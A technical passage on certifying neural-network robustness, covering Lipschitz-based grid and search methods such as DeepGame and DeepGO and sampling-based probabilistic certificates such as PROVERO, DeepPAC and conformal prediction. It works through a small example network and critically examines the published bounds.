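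The grid distance is the distance from x₀ to the nearest violation on the grid. It is an upper bound on the maximum safe radius because every grid point is an input. A lower bound requires an argument that no closer violation lies between the grid points.

### The margin condition

Suppose the score of class a has Lipschitz constant L_a and that of class b has L_b. If the input moves by a distance of 1, the lead of a over b can shrink by at most L_a + L_b. A grid point with label a therefore has the same label as every input within ρ of it, apart from possible ties, if

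margin at the grid point ≥ ρ × (largest L_a + L_b over all other classes b).

In the example network, h₁ + h₂ = max(0, x₁ + |x₂|, 2x₁). If both inputs move by at most δ, each term changes by at most 2δ, so the violation score s has Lipschitz constant 2 under L∞. With τ = 0.4, each input can take the values −0.8, −0.4, 0, 0.4 and 0.8, which gives 25 grid points. The covering radius is 0.2, so every grid point needs a margin of at least 0.4.

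The condition holds for c = 2.5. The largest value of h₁ + h₂ on the grid is 1.6, at the points with x₁ = 0.8, so the smallest margin is 0.9. These 25 evaluations prove that the square contains no violation. They also show that h₁ + h₂ is at most 1.6 + 0.4 = 2, which is its true maximum, so the same grid proves safety for every c above 2. This includes c = 2.01, for which cutting the square into strips and applying interval bounds took more than 200 pieces. The grid happens to suit this network, because the maximum at (1, 0) lies exactly 0.2 from the grid point (0.8, 0) and s rises at its full rate of 2 between them.

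For c = 1.8, no grid point violates the property, although a violation lies at (0.9, 0). But the five grid points with x₁ = 0.8 have a margin of 0.2, half of what the margin condition requires, so the method can't issue a certificate.

With the same five values per coordinate, a 784-pixel image would have 5⁷⁸⁴ grid points, about 10⁵⁴⁸. Wu describes the number of grid points as proportional to the Lipschitz constant, but this is true only for a network with a single input. Doubling the constant halves the spacing that the margin condition allows, which multiplies the number of grid points by 2ⁿ for a network with n inputs.

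### Whether the error bound can apply near an adversarial example

Wu and colleagues' main theorem assumes that the margin condition holds at every grid point in the perturbation set. It then concludes that the distance to the nearest grid violation exceeds the maximum safe radius by at most ρ:

grid distance − ρ ≤ maximum safe radius ≤ grid distance.

The thesis repeats the theorem with the same assumption. The assumption is so strong that it leaves almost no room for an adversarial example.

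Suppose that the perturbation set contains an adversarial example. Somewhere on the straight line from x₀ to that example the label changes, and at the point of change two classes tie for the highest score. This point lies within ρ of some grid point. But if the grid point's margin is larger than the condition requires, its label has strictly the highest score everywhere within ρ, so no tie can occur there. The assumption therefore rules out the adversarial example. When the set has no adversarial example, Wu and colleagues assign the true radius and the grid distance the same placeholder, a value just above the radius of the set. The theorem's bound then holds trivially, because the two values are equal and so differ by no more than ρ.

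The exceptions occur when a margin exactly equals the required value. In the example with c = 2 and τ = 0.4, the margin at (0.8, 0) is exactly 0.4 and the condition holds, but every point on the right edge of the square is a tie and counts as a violation. The label can also change completely, but only if the boundary between two labels runs exactly along the edges of the balls and the scores change at the maximum rate all the way there.

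As a step toward the theorem, Wu derives the same error bound from a weaker assumption. It requires every grid point to be a misclassification aggregator, meaning that if any input within ρ of the grid point has a wrong label, so does the grid point. A misclassified grid point always satisfies this, so only the grid points that keep the original label need checking. Under L∞, the assumption can hold even if the set contains adversarial examples.

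Under L2, the assumption can't hold for any image with an adversarial example in the perturbation set. With 784 pixels, ρ is 14τ, while neighbouring grid points are only τ apart. The ball around x₀ therefore contains all of its neighbours on the grid, so under the assumption they have the original label. Repeating this step from each neighbour extends the original label to the whole perturbation set. The same argument works for any network with four or more inputs, and a finer grid doesn't help, because ρ shrinks in proportion to τ.

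The grid still provides two separate guarantees. Any violation on the grid gives an upper bound without further conditions. If the balls around the grid points whose margin exceeds the required minimum cover the ball of radius r around x₀, no violation lies within r. With c = 1.8 and τ = 0.1, the grid has 441 points. It now includes (0.9, 0), which violates the property, so the maximum safe radius is at most 0.9. At this spacing the required margin is 0.1, and all grid points up to distance 0.8 have a margin of at least 0.2. Their balls cover everything up to distance 0.85, so the maximum safe radius lies between 0.85 and 0.9. The gap is this narrow because the boundary fits the grid well, and the theorem doesn't guarantee a narrow gap in advance.

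### Searching the grid as a game

Enumerating 10⁵⁴⁸ points is infeasible, so Wu and colleagues search the grid selectively. They describe the search as a game between two players who take turns. Player I picks a feature, which is one of the non-overlapping groups of pixels that make up the image, and Player II raises or lowers one pixel in that group by τ. DeepGame can form the groups with SIFT, a standard algorithm that locates distinctive points in an image, or from a map of how strongly each pixel affects the network's output. The game ends when the changed image violates the property or leaves the perturbation set.

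To find the maximum safe radius, both players try to reach the nearest violation. With optimal play, the final distance equals the distance to the nearest violation on the grid. Since the players cooperate, the game amounts to an ordinary search for a minimum. The two roles organise the choice of pixels but don't reduce the number of grid points a complete search must consider.

DeepGame computes upper bounds with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible moves. In each round, it follows moves that led to nearby violations in earlier rounds, adds a new move, completes the game with random moves and records the result. In the example with c = 1.8 and τ = 0.1, an early round might make ten moves on x₂ and eight on x₁ and end at (0.8, 1), a violation at L∞ distance 1. A later round could make nine moves on x₁ alone and reach (0.9, 0). These upper bounds require no Lipschitz constant.

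DeepGame computes lower bounds with A*, a search algorithm from route planning. For each unfinished branch of the tree, A* estimates the distance from x₀ to the nearest violation reachable from that branch, and it always extends the branch with the lowest estimate. The heuristic that produces these estimates is admissible if they never exceed the true distances. With an admissible heuristic, the lowest estimate among the unfinished branches is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest grid violation, because any violation not yet found must lie on one of those branches.

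For an input with label a, the margin divided by the largest L_a + L_b gives an admissible estimate at the start of the search, because no violation can lie closer than that. For c = 1.8, the margin at the origin is 1.8 and the estimate is 1.8/2 = 0.9, which is the true radius.

### What DeepGame found

Wu and colleagues ran both searches on an image from MNIST, a standard set of 28 × 28-pixel images of handwritten digits. Under L2, the upper bound reached 2.84 and the lower bound 0.012. The adversarial example at 2.84 is about as far from the original as an image with every pixel changed by 0.1. The lower bound is 237 times smaller and, even if valid, would cover little more than a change of one grey level in nine pixels of an 8-bit image.

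The A* search was also slow, with iterations taking minutes to hours and getting longer as the tree grew. In a separate scaling test, the gap between the bounds widened as the number of features increased.

It is also doubtful that 0.012 is a lower bound on the maximum safe radius. A* bounds the distance to the nearest violation on the grid, and extending that bound to all inputs requires subtracting ρ, which is 14τ here. The result is positive only if τ is below 0.00086. Even a spacing of one grey level in an 8-bit image, 1/255 or about 0.0039, would make the correction 0.055. Wu and colleagues don't state which τ they used in this run, and their appendix gives τ = 1 only for a different experiment. Subtracting ρ is also justified only under the theorem's assumption, which can't hold in a perturbation set that includes the adversarial example at 2.84.

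The correction is unnecessary if the network receives only 8-bit images and the grid spacing is 1/255, because the grid contains every possible image. The certificate would cover only 8-bit images, and a complete search would still be infeasible.

The experiment with τ = 1 compared DeepGame with programs that search for adversarial examples. It measured distance by the number of changed pixels and used A* with an inadmissible heuristic. The heuristic's estimates can exceed the true distance, so the lowest one is not a lower bound. The comparison tests DeepGame as an attack and provides no evidence about its certificates. Wu explains that a pixel count doesn't fit the Lipschitz argument, because changing one pixel slightly and changing it completely both count as a distance of 1 but can have very different effects on the scores.

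Wu's thesis includes a second tool, DeepTRE, for bounding this distance. It examines all single pixels, then all pairs, then all sets of three. For a difficult image from a reduced-size version of MNIST, the bounds after single pixels were 1 and 27. After pairs they were 2 and 3, and after sets of three they met at 3, so no change to fewer than three pixels alters the label. The bounds can meet exactly because this distance is a whole number. The amount of computation grows quickly with the size of the sets. A full-size MNIST image has 306,936 pairs of pixels and about 80 million sets of three, and Wu's convergence tests on full-size images stopped at pairs.

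Wu also used DeepTRE to compare seven digit classifiers on 1,000 images. The most accurate one classified 99.41% of the test images correctly, but its average safe radius was smaller than that of a simpler network with 97.95% accuracy.

### Feature robustness and the competitive game

In the second version of the game, the players compete. Player II still tries to reach a violation with the smallest total change, while Player I picks features to make that change as large as possible. Wu and colleagues call the result of optimal play the feature robustness of the input. It is never smaller than the maximum safe radius.

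Wu uses a picture divided into sky, trees, a cat and grass to illustrate a simpler variant, in which Player I commits to one feature. An attacker who can change any pixel needs to change only two to change the label. An attacker restricted to a single feature needs three pixels in the sky or the cat, four in the trees and five in the grass. The feature robustness is the largest of these single-feature counts, 5. The label is safe if the attacker can change up to four pixels but only in the grass, while no choice of feature protects it if the attacker can change seven.

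If each input of the example network is a feature and c = 1.8, changing x₁ alone reaches a violation at 0.9. Changing x₂ alone gives h₁ + h₂ = |x₂|, which is at most 1, so it never reaches a violation, and Player II cannot win if Player I always picks x₂.

Such results apply only if something outside the network restricts the changes to the chosen feature, as when dirt can fall on only one part of a traffic sign. If an attacker can choose any pixels, the relevant distance is the maximum safe radius. A network can be robust to changes within each feature and still be vulnerable to changes that combine features. In Wu's picture, changing two pixels within any single feature doesn't produce an adversarial example, but changing two pixels across different features can.

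For lower bounds in the competitive game, DeepGame uses alpha-beta pruning, which chess programs use to skip moves that cannot affect the result. If the search has established that the grass requires five pixels and then finds a violation in the sky with three, it can stop examining the sky, because the sky needs at most three and Player I will prefer the grass. An unfinished search can still give a lower bound if it counts each open branch at the distance already covered, because further moves can only add to that distance. Wu and colleagues ran the competitive game on images from CIFAR-10 and on traffic signs.

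The error bound for feature robustness uses the same margin condition at every grid point, so it has the same weakness. A perturbation set that satisfies the condition contains almost no violations for Player II to find.

### DeepGO and adaptive grids

A fixed grid evaluates the network as densely in flat regions as in steep ones. *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) introduced DeepGO, a tool that uses the Lipschitz constant to choose where to evaluate the network next. It computes the largest and smallest values an output can take on the perturbation set, and so determines whether the set contains an adversarial example.

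With one input, the method evaluates the function at two points and draws a line from each value, rising towards the other point at the rate K, the Lipschitz constant. The function can't exceed these lines, so the height where they cross is an upper bound on the maximum between the two points. The method then evaluates the function at the input where they cross, draws new lines, and repeats until the highest crossing is close enough to the highest value found.

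Along the line x₂ = 0, with K = 2, h₁ + h₂ is 0 at x₁ = −1 and 2 at x₁ = 1. The bounding lines from these points cross at x₁ = 0.5 with a height of 3, so the maximum lies between 2 and 3. A third evaluation, at x₁ = 0.5, gives 1. The new bounding lines cross at a height of 2 on each side of 0.5, so the maximum is exactly 2. This proves safety along x₂ = 0 for c = 2.5.

For two inputs, DeepGO nests one search inside another. For each value of x₁ that the outer search tries, an inner search finds the maximum over x₂. Each further input adds another nested search, which multiplies the number of evaluations. At 20 evaluations per search, a network with five inputs needs 20⁵ = 3.2 million evaluations. Even at three per search, 784 inputs would need 3⁷⁸⁴, or about 10³⁷⁴.

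DeepGO's developers emphasise that its performance doesn't depend on the size of the network, unlike that of constraint-based tools such as Reluplex and SHERLOCK. The number of neurons doesn't enter the calculation, although each evaluation of a larger network takes longer and a larger Lipschitz constant requires more evaluations. The limit is instead the number of inputs. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) likewise describes DeepGO as able to handle state-of-the-art networks but restricted by the number of input dimensions that change. DeepGO suits a controller with a few sensors, or a question about a few pixels in a large image.

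### How to obtain a valid constant

All of these bounds fail if the Lipschitz constant is too small. Wu and colleagues assume that a constant exists and work with a chosen spacing τ, since a tight constant is difficult to estimate, but certifying a particular network requires a numerical value for the constant.

Sampling can't guarantee an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant K. *Model-Agnostic Reachability Analysis on Deep Neural Networks* (2023) uses the same kind of search as DeepGO but estimates K during the search by multiplying the steepest slope between successive evaluations by a factor η above 1. This estimate exceeds the true constant in the limit of infinitely many evaluations, but after a finite number it may be too low, and the bounds could then be wrong. In the example network, s is flat wherever x₁ ≤ −|x₂|, so evaluations confined to that region would give an estimate of zero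 for any η. CLEVER, which estimates the safe radius by applying extreme value statistics to sampled gradients, also lacks a strict guarantee.

A valid Lipschitz constant for the whole network can be computed from the weights by multiplying the constants of its layers. For L∞, the constant of a layer's weighted sums is the largest sum of absolute weights that feed into one unit. For L1, it is the largest sum of absolute weights that leave one input. For L2, it is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch a straight-line distance. A ReLU never increases distances, so its constant is 1.

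In the example, the first layer computes x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, and the second adds the two units. The network is linear for each of the four combinations of active and inactive units, and the true constants come from these four cases. The last column gives the radius that the product certifies around the origin for c = 1.8, where the true radius is 0.9.

| Distance | First layer | Second layer | Product | True constant | Certified radius |
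|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0.45 |
| L2 | √2 | √2 | 2 | 2 | 0.9 |
| L1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.9 |

Under L∞, the product is twice the true constant, for the same reason that interval bounds gave 4 instead of 2. Such overestimates multiply across layers, so if each of ten layers contributed a factor of 2, the product would be 1,024 times too large and the certified radius 1,024 times too small. Finding the true constant by checking every combination of active and inactive units works for two ReLUs but not for 300.

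### Networks built to have a small constant

With a valid Lipschitz constant, we can compute a certificate without a grid or a search by running the network once on x₀ and dividing the margin by the constant. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of ten years of such methods, points out that nearly every network built from standard layers has a finite Lipschitz constant, except those that use attention, the mechanism behind transformers. A finite constant is therefore unremarkable, and the review calls for ways to build networks whose constant is known and to make the resulting certificates large enough to be useful.

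The certified radius depends on the ratio of the margin to the constant. Multiplying all the scores by 10 increases both tenfold and leaves the radius unchanged. Training must therefore produce wide margins while the network's design keeps the constant fixed.

The certified radius also depends on how one measures the constant. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) uses one constant K for the whole vector of class scores, while Wu and colleagues use a separate constant for each score. If the vector moves by at most K per unit of L2 distance, the difference between two of its entries changes by at most √2·K per unit, so the certified radius is the margin divided by √2·K. Using K as a separate limit on each score would give the margin divided by 2K, about 30% smaller.

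The example network shows why orthogonal layers and the L2 norm are attractive. Its first layer turns or reflects the square and stretches every distance by exactly √2. Dividing its weights by √2 would make the layer orthogonal, so that it preserves L2 distances. In a stack of orthogonal layers, the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is exactly 1 at any depth, so it doesn't become looser as the network grows.

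Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, applied this idea to networks with 1 to 2 billion parameters. Their training method keeps the layers orthogonal as it updates the weights. They replace the usual convolutions with shifts of the image and use a nonlinear function, β-Abs, that keeps the Lipschitz constant at 1. At an L2 radius of 1 on ImageNet, a large set of photographs, they report certified robust accuracy (the share of images classified correctly with a certificate) up to 8% higher than that of earlier Lipschitz networks. The largest of these networks has more than ten times as many parameters as the largest in VNN-COMP.

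These numbers don't show that Lipschitz certification can replace exact verification, because LipNeXt's certificates apply to networks designed for the purpose, while an exact verifier can also take an existing network. The radius is also small when spread across a whole image. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, and if each lies between 0 and 1, an L2 distance of 1 spread evenly changes each value by about 0.0026, which is less than one grey level. An attacker could instead concentrate the whole change in a few pixels.

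Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, reports that the check takes milliseconds per input, whereas the exact verifier in Kaulen's experiment had a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The calculation is also simple enough for a formal proof that the certifying program is correct. Such a proof normally treats the network as if it computed with exact real numbers, but Murray found false certificates caused by rounding when the network runs. The bound in Murray's own method includes a limit on the rounding error.

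## Bounding the failure probability by random sampling

The number of points in a grid that covers a perturbation set grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions, and an exact verifier may run out of time on a large network. Random sampling avoids both problems because it only has to bound the violation probability p. The tester runs the network on independent random inputs, counts the violations and converts the count into an upper limit on p. The number of samples needed for a given limit does not depend on the size of the network or on whether it has two input dimensions or 150,528.

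### Planning the test

Before drawing any samples, the tester chooses the input distribution, the largest violation probability acceptable for the application, the confidence level 1 − δ, and the number of samples N. Suppose a manufacturer accepts a violation probability of at most 0.0001 under uniform inputs and wants 95% confidence, so δ = 0.05.

N independent samples all avoid a violation with probability (1 − p)^N, which falls as p rises. Setting this probability equal to δ and solving for p gives the limit that a sample without violations supports:

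p ≤ 1 − δ^(1/N).

If the true p were above this limit, a sample with no failures would occur with probability below δ. The procedure therefore gives a false limit in fewer than 5% of uses.

For a limit of 0.0001 at 95% confidence, N must be at least ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999, which rounds up to 29,956. At that confidence the limit is roughly 3/N, so a limit ten times lower takes ten times as many samples. Raising the confidence to 99% while keeping the limit at 0.0001 increases N much less, to 46,050.

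| Clean samples | Upper limit on p (95% confidence) | Chance that the network with c = 1.9996 gives a clean sample |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0030 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 0.00030 | 37% |
| 29,956 | 0.00010 | 5% |
| 100,000 | 0.000030 | 0.005% |

The network with c = 1.9996 has a violation probability of 0.00010001, just above the tolerated 0.0001. A clean sample of 29,956 would falsely certify it, and this happens in just under 5% of uses, as the confidence level allows. The network with c = 2.5 always gives a clean sample, but no sample size brings the upper limit on its violation probability to zero.

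One optimised 152-layer network was reported to take an average of 70.9 milliseconds per input. At that speed, 29,956 samples take about 35 minutes. Bounding the failure probability at one in a billion would take almost seven years, so rarer failures call for multi-level splitting.

### When violations appear

If k of the N samples violate the property, the Clopper-Pearson interval gives a lower and an upper limit on p. The upper limit is the value of p at which k or fewer violations would occur with probability δ/2:

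Σ (from i = 0 to k) of C(N, i) pⁱ (1 − p)^(N−i) = δ/2,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i samples out of N. The lower limit is the value at which k or more violations would occur with probability δ/2, or zero if k = 0. A certificate needs only the upper limit, so the tester can replace δ/2 with δ there. With k = 0, this gives the zero-failure bound again.

For the network with c = 1.8, whose violation probability is 0.0525, a typical sample of 100 has 5 violations, which gives a 95% interval of 1.6% to 11.3%. With 50 violations in 1,000 samples, the interval narrows to 3.7% to 6.5%.

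The tester can also plan to allow a few violations. To show with 95% confidence that the failure probability is at most 0.0001, the tester needs about 47,400 samples if one violation is allowed and about 63,000 if two are.

Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, recommend this exact calculation over the Agresti-Coull interval, an approximation that can mislead when samples are few or p is close to zero. In their example, 2 of 30 samples violate the property and the question is whether p is at most 1%. The exact 95% interval runs from 0.8% to 22%, so the data cannot show that it is. Mu and Lim calculate an Agresti-Coull lower limit of 1.5% and treat it as grounds to conclude that p is at most 1%, but a lower limit above 1% suggests the opposite. A certificate requires the upper limit to be below the tolerated value.

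### Stopping early and issuing many certificates

The 95% confidence level applies only to a single planned test. Suppose a tester discards every batch with a violation and draws another 29,956 samples until one batch is clean. For the network with c = 1.9996, each batch is clean 5% of the time, so the chance of a false certificate within 14 batches is 51%. By repeating the test enough times, the tester can certify any network whose violation probability is below 1.

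Testing many inputs raises a similar problem. If 200 of 1,000 photographs have violation probabilities above the tolerated limit, separate tests at 95% confidence could falsely certify about 10 of them. The tester can prevent this by setting δ = 0.05/1,000 for each photograph. The probability of at least one error is at most the sum of the individual error probabilities (the union bound), so all the certificates are correct together with 95% confidence. Each photograph then needs 99,030 samples, about 3.3 times as many as before.

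The same adjustment applies when a tester tries several radii and reports the largest one that passes, or tests several networks and publishes the best result. The tester has to count the unsuccessful attempts too.

### Sequential testing with PROVERO

A fixed sample size wastes samples when the answer becomes clear early. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) presents PROVERO, which can stop early because it divides the allowed error probability δ among its tests in advance. The user sets δ, a threshold θ and a tolerance η. PROVERO is meant to answer "Yes" with probability at least 1 − δ if p ≤ θ, and "No" with at least that probability if p > θ + η. If p lies between θ and θ + η, either answer is acceptable.

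A "Yes" therefore rules out only probabilities above θ + η. In their experiments on adversarial attacks, Baluta and colleagues set both θ and η to 0.001 and δ to 0.01, so a "Yes" supports p ≤ 0.002 at 99% confidence.

PROVERO first tests whether p is far below θ, then whether it is far above θ + η. If neither test settles the question, it narrows the gap and tests again. For the network with c = 1.8, with θ = 0.1, η = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, the first test draws about 150 samples, and PROVERO returns "Yes" only if none is a violation, which is very unlikely here. The second test draws about 40 samples, and PROVERO would return "No" if more than about a third were violations. The third draws about 2,100 samples, and PROVERO returns "Yes" if the observed rate is at most 7.3%. Because the true rate is 5.25%, PROVERO almost certainly stops there, after about 2,300 samples in total.

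Estimating p to the same tolerance with a fixed sample size would take more than 55 million samples by Baluta and colleagues' comparison formula. They estimate this would take 1,083 hours of GPU time for the 152-layer network. In their example, where p = 0.3, PROVERO needs 4,246 samples. The advantage disappears when p is very close to θ.

PROVERO can wrongly answer "No" more often than its stated error limit allows. That limit comes from a Chernoff bound, which bounds how far an observed rate is likely to stray from the true one, but the printed form can fail for deviations larger than p. With θ = η = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, the first test for "No" draws about 16 samples and answers "No" if any of them is a violation. An input with p = 0.001 should receive "Yes" at least 99% of the time, but this test alone rejects it about 1.6% of the time. A false "Yes" depends on deviations in the other direction,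 where the bound is valid, so the flaw only makes PROVERO too strict.

The guarantee assumes only that the samples are independent and that the network carries no information between runs. The tool does not need access to the weights. Baluta and colleagues applied it to 38 networks with up to about 50 million hidden units, allowing at most 2,000 seconds per image.

They also used PROVERO to find, for each image, the largest radius at which the violation probability stays below the threshold, and compared it with the distance at which PGD found an adversarial example. Across images, the correlation between the two was 0.96 for one digit classifier and 0.69 for another. The radius may therefore help rank inputs or networks by robustness, but it is not a lower bound on the maximum safe radius.

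### Using the scores as well as the count

Counting violations discards information about how close the other samples came to violating the property. A tolerance limit uses the scores themselves. If M is the largest score among N independent samples, then with confidence 1 − δ, at most a fraction 1 − δ^(1/N) of all inputs have a score above M. The proof is the same as for the zero-failure bound. For example, the probability that 29,956 samples all miss the top 0.01% of scores is about 5%.

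In the example network, the largest of 29,956 sampled values of h₁ + h₂ will typically be about 1.9999. The tester can then say with 95% confidence that at most 0.01% of inputs produce a larger value. The same bound holds for every higher threshold c, so the tester does not have to choose c in advance.

Setting limits on both sides, such as a range for a predicted position, takes more samples than setting one limit. To cover 95% of outputs with 95% confidence, the largest of 59 samples is enough for an upper limit, but a range from the smallest to the largest sample requires 93. Neither calculation assumes a particular shape for the distribution of outputs. The remaining outputs are not bounded, so if the largest sampled score is −0.5, the true maximum could still be zero or higher.

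DeepPAC (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") goes further by learning a simple model of the scores. Li, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Practical Robustness Analysis for DNNs based on PAC-Model Learning*, fit an affine function, a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, to the difference between each wrong label's score and the original label's. The fit also produces a margin λ, the largest error on any sampled input. DeepPAC then maximises each affine function over the whole L∞ ball, which is easy, and certifies the network if every maximum plus λ is below zero.

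For the example network, the best affine approximation to h₁ + h₂ on the square is x₁ + 1/2, with an error of at most 1/2. With enough samples, the learned model approaches this function, and the upper limit approaches x₁ + 1, which is at most 2. DeepPAC would therefore certify c = 2.5 but not c = 1.8.

The method does not assume that the network is nearly affine. A poor fit increases λ and makes a certificate harder to obtain. Its guarantee comes from scenario optimisation, a technique for problems with infinitely many constraints that enforces only a random sample of them. If the fit has m adjustable numbers, then

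K ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + m)

samples ensure, with confidence 1 − δ, that the error exceeds λ on at most a fraction ε of inputs. For the example network, m = 4, so ε = 0.0001 and 95% confidence require about 140,000 samples. Fitting one score difference on a 784-pixel image with all its coefficients at once would require about 15.8 million.

The learned model covers the whole ball, but the network may differ from it on the exceptional fraction ε, where an adversarial example could lie. The method therefore still proves only that p ≤ ε for the network under uniform sampling. Li, Sun and colleagues argue that their criterion is closer to strict robustness because it also requires the learned model to be safe everywhere. They report that DeepPAC used fewer samples and less time than PROVERO in tests with 20 networks.

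### Conformal prediction and the VNN-COMP score

Conformal prediction uses fresh samples to calibrate a prediction. It can be applied to reachability analysis, which computes the set of outputs a network can produce. The tester starts with a predicted region and measures how far each of N sampled outputs falls outside it. Enlarging the region by the k-th smallest distance makes it contain the next random output with probability at least k/(N + 1). If every output in the enlarged region satisfies the property, the next random input is safe with at least that probability.

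The probability is taken over both the calibration samples and the next input. With 9,999 calibration samples and k = N, it is 99.99%. This is an average over possible calibration sets, and an unlucky set can produce a region that covers less. If the distances vary continuously, the chance that a particular region covers at least 99.99% of outputs is only 63%. Raising that chance to 95% takes 29,956 samples, the same number as for a tolerance limit.

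NNV, a tool from Vanderbilt University, ordinarily proves properties by computing a set that contains every possible output. For VNN-COMP 2025, its developers added a conformal method that scales better to large networks. The competition had no separate category for probabilistic results, so a conformal "holds" that was counted as correct earned the same 10 points as a proof. The competition's properties concern every input, but the conformal method gives only a probabilistic guarantee about a random input.

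Under the scoring rules, the penalty for a wrong answer is only 15 times the reward for a correct one, so guessing "holds" has a higher expected score than reporting "unknown" whenever the chance of a penalty is below 1 in 16.

NNV placed fifth of seven in the regular track, with 796.4 points and 747 properties reported as true across all its methods. The organisers had found that rounding could make the same input violate a property on one computer and satisfy it on another, so Kaulen and colleagues also calculated an alternative ranking that accepted counterexamples even if they missed a violation by up to 0.000001. Under this rule, NNV had 19 incorrect results instead of none and fell to sixth place. The conformal method is not necessarily responsible, since NeuralSAT's incorrect results also rose, from 5 to 17.

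SobolBox, which relies on sampled outputs, lost far more. The number of properties it reported as true fell from 1,122 to 740, and its incorrect results rose from 55 to 437. Sampling rarely finds violations that occur only at the edge of a perturbation set, so a tool that treats a sample with no violations as proof will miss many of them.

### Choosing the input distribution

Uniform samples are convenient but may not resemble the inputs the network will receive. In the network with c = 1.8, every violation has x₁ of at least 0.8. If a sensor never reports x₁ above 0.5, the violation probability in operation is zero, although it is 0.0525 under uniform inputs. If the sensor usually reports values near (1, 0), the probability is close to 1.

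Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, measured the effect of the distribution on real classifiers. Their benchmark covers 229 networks of ten designs, trained on seven image datasets, and compares training methods by how often the networks keep the correct label under random noise. The table shows the percentage of noisy inputs that the network labelled correctly, for the ResNet-18 design on CIFAR-10. It includes only images that the network classified correctly before the noise was added.

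| Training | Noise radius | Uniform | Gaussian | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.03 | 97.64% | 96.16% | 96.04% |
| Standard | 0.08 | 76.19% | 61.88% | 60.98% |
| Standard | 0.12 | 47.07% | 30.60% | 29.79% |
| On PGD examples | 0.03 | 99.63% | 99.48% | 99.47% |
| On PGD examples | 0.08 | 97.89% | 96.68% | 96.59% |
| On PGD examples | 0.12 | 94.85% | 91.54% | 91.29% |

At a radius of 0.08, the standard network fails on about 24% of inputs with uniform noise and 38% with Gaussian noise. A certificate that allowed a 30% failure rate at this radius would therefore be true for uniform noise but false for Gaussian noise.

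Recorded inputs can provide an operational distribution, but the binomial formulas require independent samples. At 30 frames per second, a car's camera produces 29,956 frames in about 17 minutes. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, and a recording may contain only one kind of weather, so these frames provide much weaker evidence than 29,956 independent scenes. The certificate also applies only while future inputs follow the recorded distribution.

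### From one input to a population

The certificates so far cover only inputs near a single input, but a manufacturer may want a figure for all the photographs that a classifier will receive. Mu and Lim define "tower robustness" as the probability that the network correctly labels a photograph drawn at random from the population and then randomly perturbed. The name comes from the tower law, under which averaging over each photograph's perturbations and then over the photographs gives the overall average.

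They test each photograph separately. An exact binomial test with significance level α checks whether the probability of misclassification around it is at most κ. If a share q of the photographs pass, their lower bound on tower robustness is

(1 − κ)(q − α)/(1 + α).

Subtracting α allows for photographs that pass by mistake. The factor 1 − κ allows for the errors permitted around photographs that deserve to pass, and all other photographs count as complete failures. Because of a sign error in the derivation, the published denominator is 1 + α when it should be 1 − α. The published bound is still valid but lower than necessary. With κ = α = 0.1 and every photograph passing, it gives 73.6%, while the corrected bound gives 90%.

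Mu and Lim compared six training methods on MNIST, at an L∞ radius of 0.1, and on CIFAR-10, at 8/255, with 10,000 test images each. On CIFAR-10, a method that trains on the worst part of the random noise (CVaR) had the highest lower bound, above 90.6%, followed by training on PGD examples, at slightly above 80%. The 90.6% figure is higher than the formula allows at the default κ = α = 0.1, so it must come from the smaller values they also tried.

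These bounds treat the share of test images that pass as the true share in the population. A Clopper-Pearson limit on q would correct this, and with 10,000 images it would change q by about one percentage point at most. It would be simpler to estimate the failure probability directly by drawing one random perturbation for each of N random photographs, counting the wrong labels and applying the Clopper-Pearson interval to that count. This method doesn't require choosing κ.

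The failure rate across a population of photographs is a poor guide to how often any particular photograph fails. A rate of 1% could mean that every photograph fails under 1% of perturbations, or that one photograph in 100 fails under all of them.

### How PRBench ranks training methods

PRBench measures robustness to noise by the average share of noisy inputs that keep the correct label, and by the share of images for which at least, say, 99% of noisy inputs do. Its main results are estimates without confidence limits. A tester needs 299 samples without a violation to show with 95% confidence that a single image meets the 99% standard. Mu and Lim criticise an earlier procedure that draws 100 samples per image and treats the observed rate as the true one. Even if none of the 100 samples is a violation, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure probability is about 3%.

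The next table gives uniform-noise results for the same CIFAR-10 design. The AutoAttack column gives the share of all test images that the network still classified correctly after AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks.

| Training | Correct without noise | Keeps label, radius 0.03 | Images at the 99% standard, radius 0.03 | Correct after AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.85% | 97.64% | 89.82% | 0.0% |
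| With uniform noise | 94.17% | 99.12% | 94.90% | 0.0% |
| On PGD examples | 83.83% | 99.63% | 98.01% | 46.34% |
| AT-PR | 86.35% | 99.68% | 98.24% | 44.01% |

AT-PR trains on adversarial examples chosen from large regions that consist entirely of adversarial examples. It took 160 seconds per pass through the training data, compared with 30 for PGD and 3 for standard training.

The standard network keeps its label under 97.64% of random perturbations, but AutoAttack defeats it on every image. Training on adversarial examples makes the network more robust to both, and Zhang and colleagues suggest there may be little practical need for methods aimed only at random noise.

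Their choice to exclude misclassified images affects that conclusion. When all images are included, the approximate share of noisy inputs that the network labels correctly is the product of the first two columns. At a radius of 0.03, this is 92.6% for standard training, 93.3% for training with uniform noise and 83.5% for training on PGD examples. The PGD-trained network makes more errors overall at this radius because it misclassifies more of the original images. At 0.12, it does better than the standard network, with about 80% correct compared with about 45%. Someone who expects only slight random noise therefore has a reason to prefer standard training or training with uniform noise.

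### Certificates for language models

The same binomial bounds apply to language models if the tester can judge each response as acceptable or not. A model may answer the same prompt differently each time because the software usually chooses words partly at random. PROVERO's analysis still holds under this randomness if each run is independent of earlier ones, so the tester must start a new conversation for every prompt. The tester must also keep the model version and settings fixed.

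If 299 independently sampled prompts produce no unacceptable response, we can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1%. This bound applies only to the distribution the prompts were sampled from.

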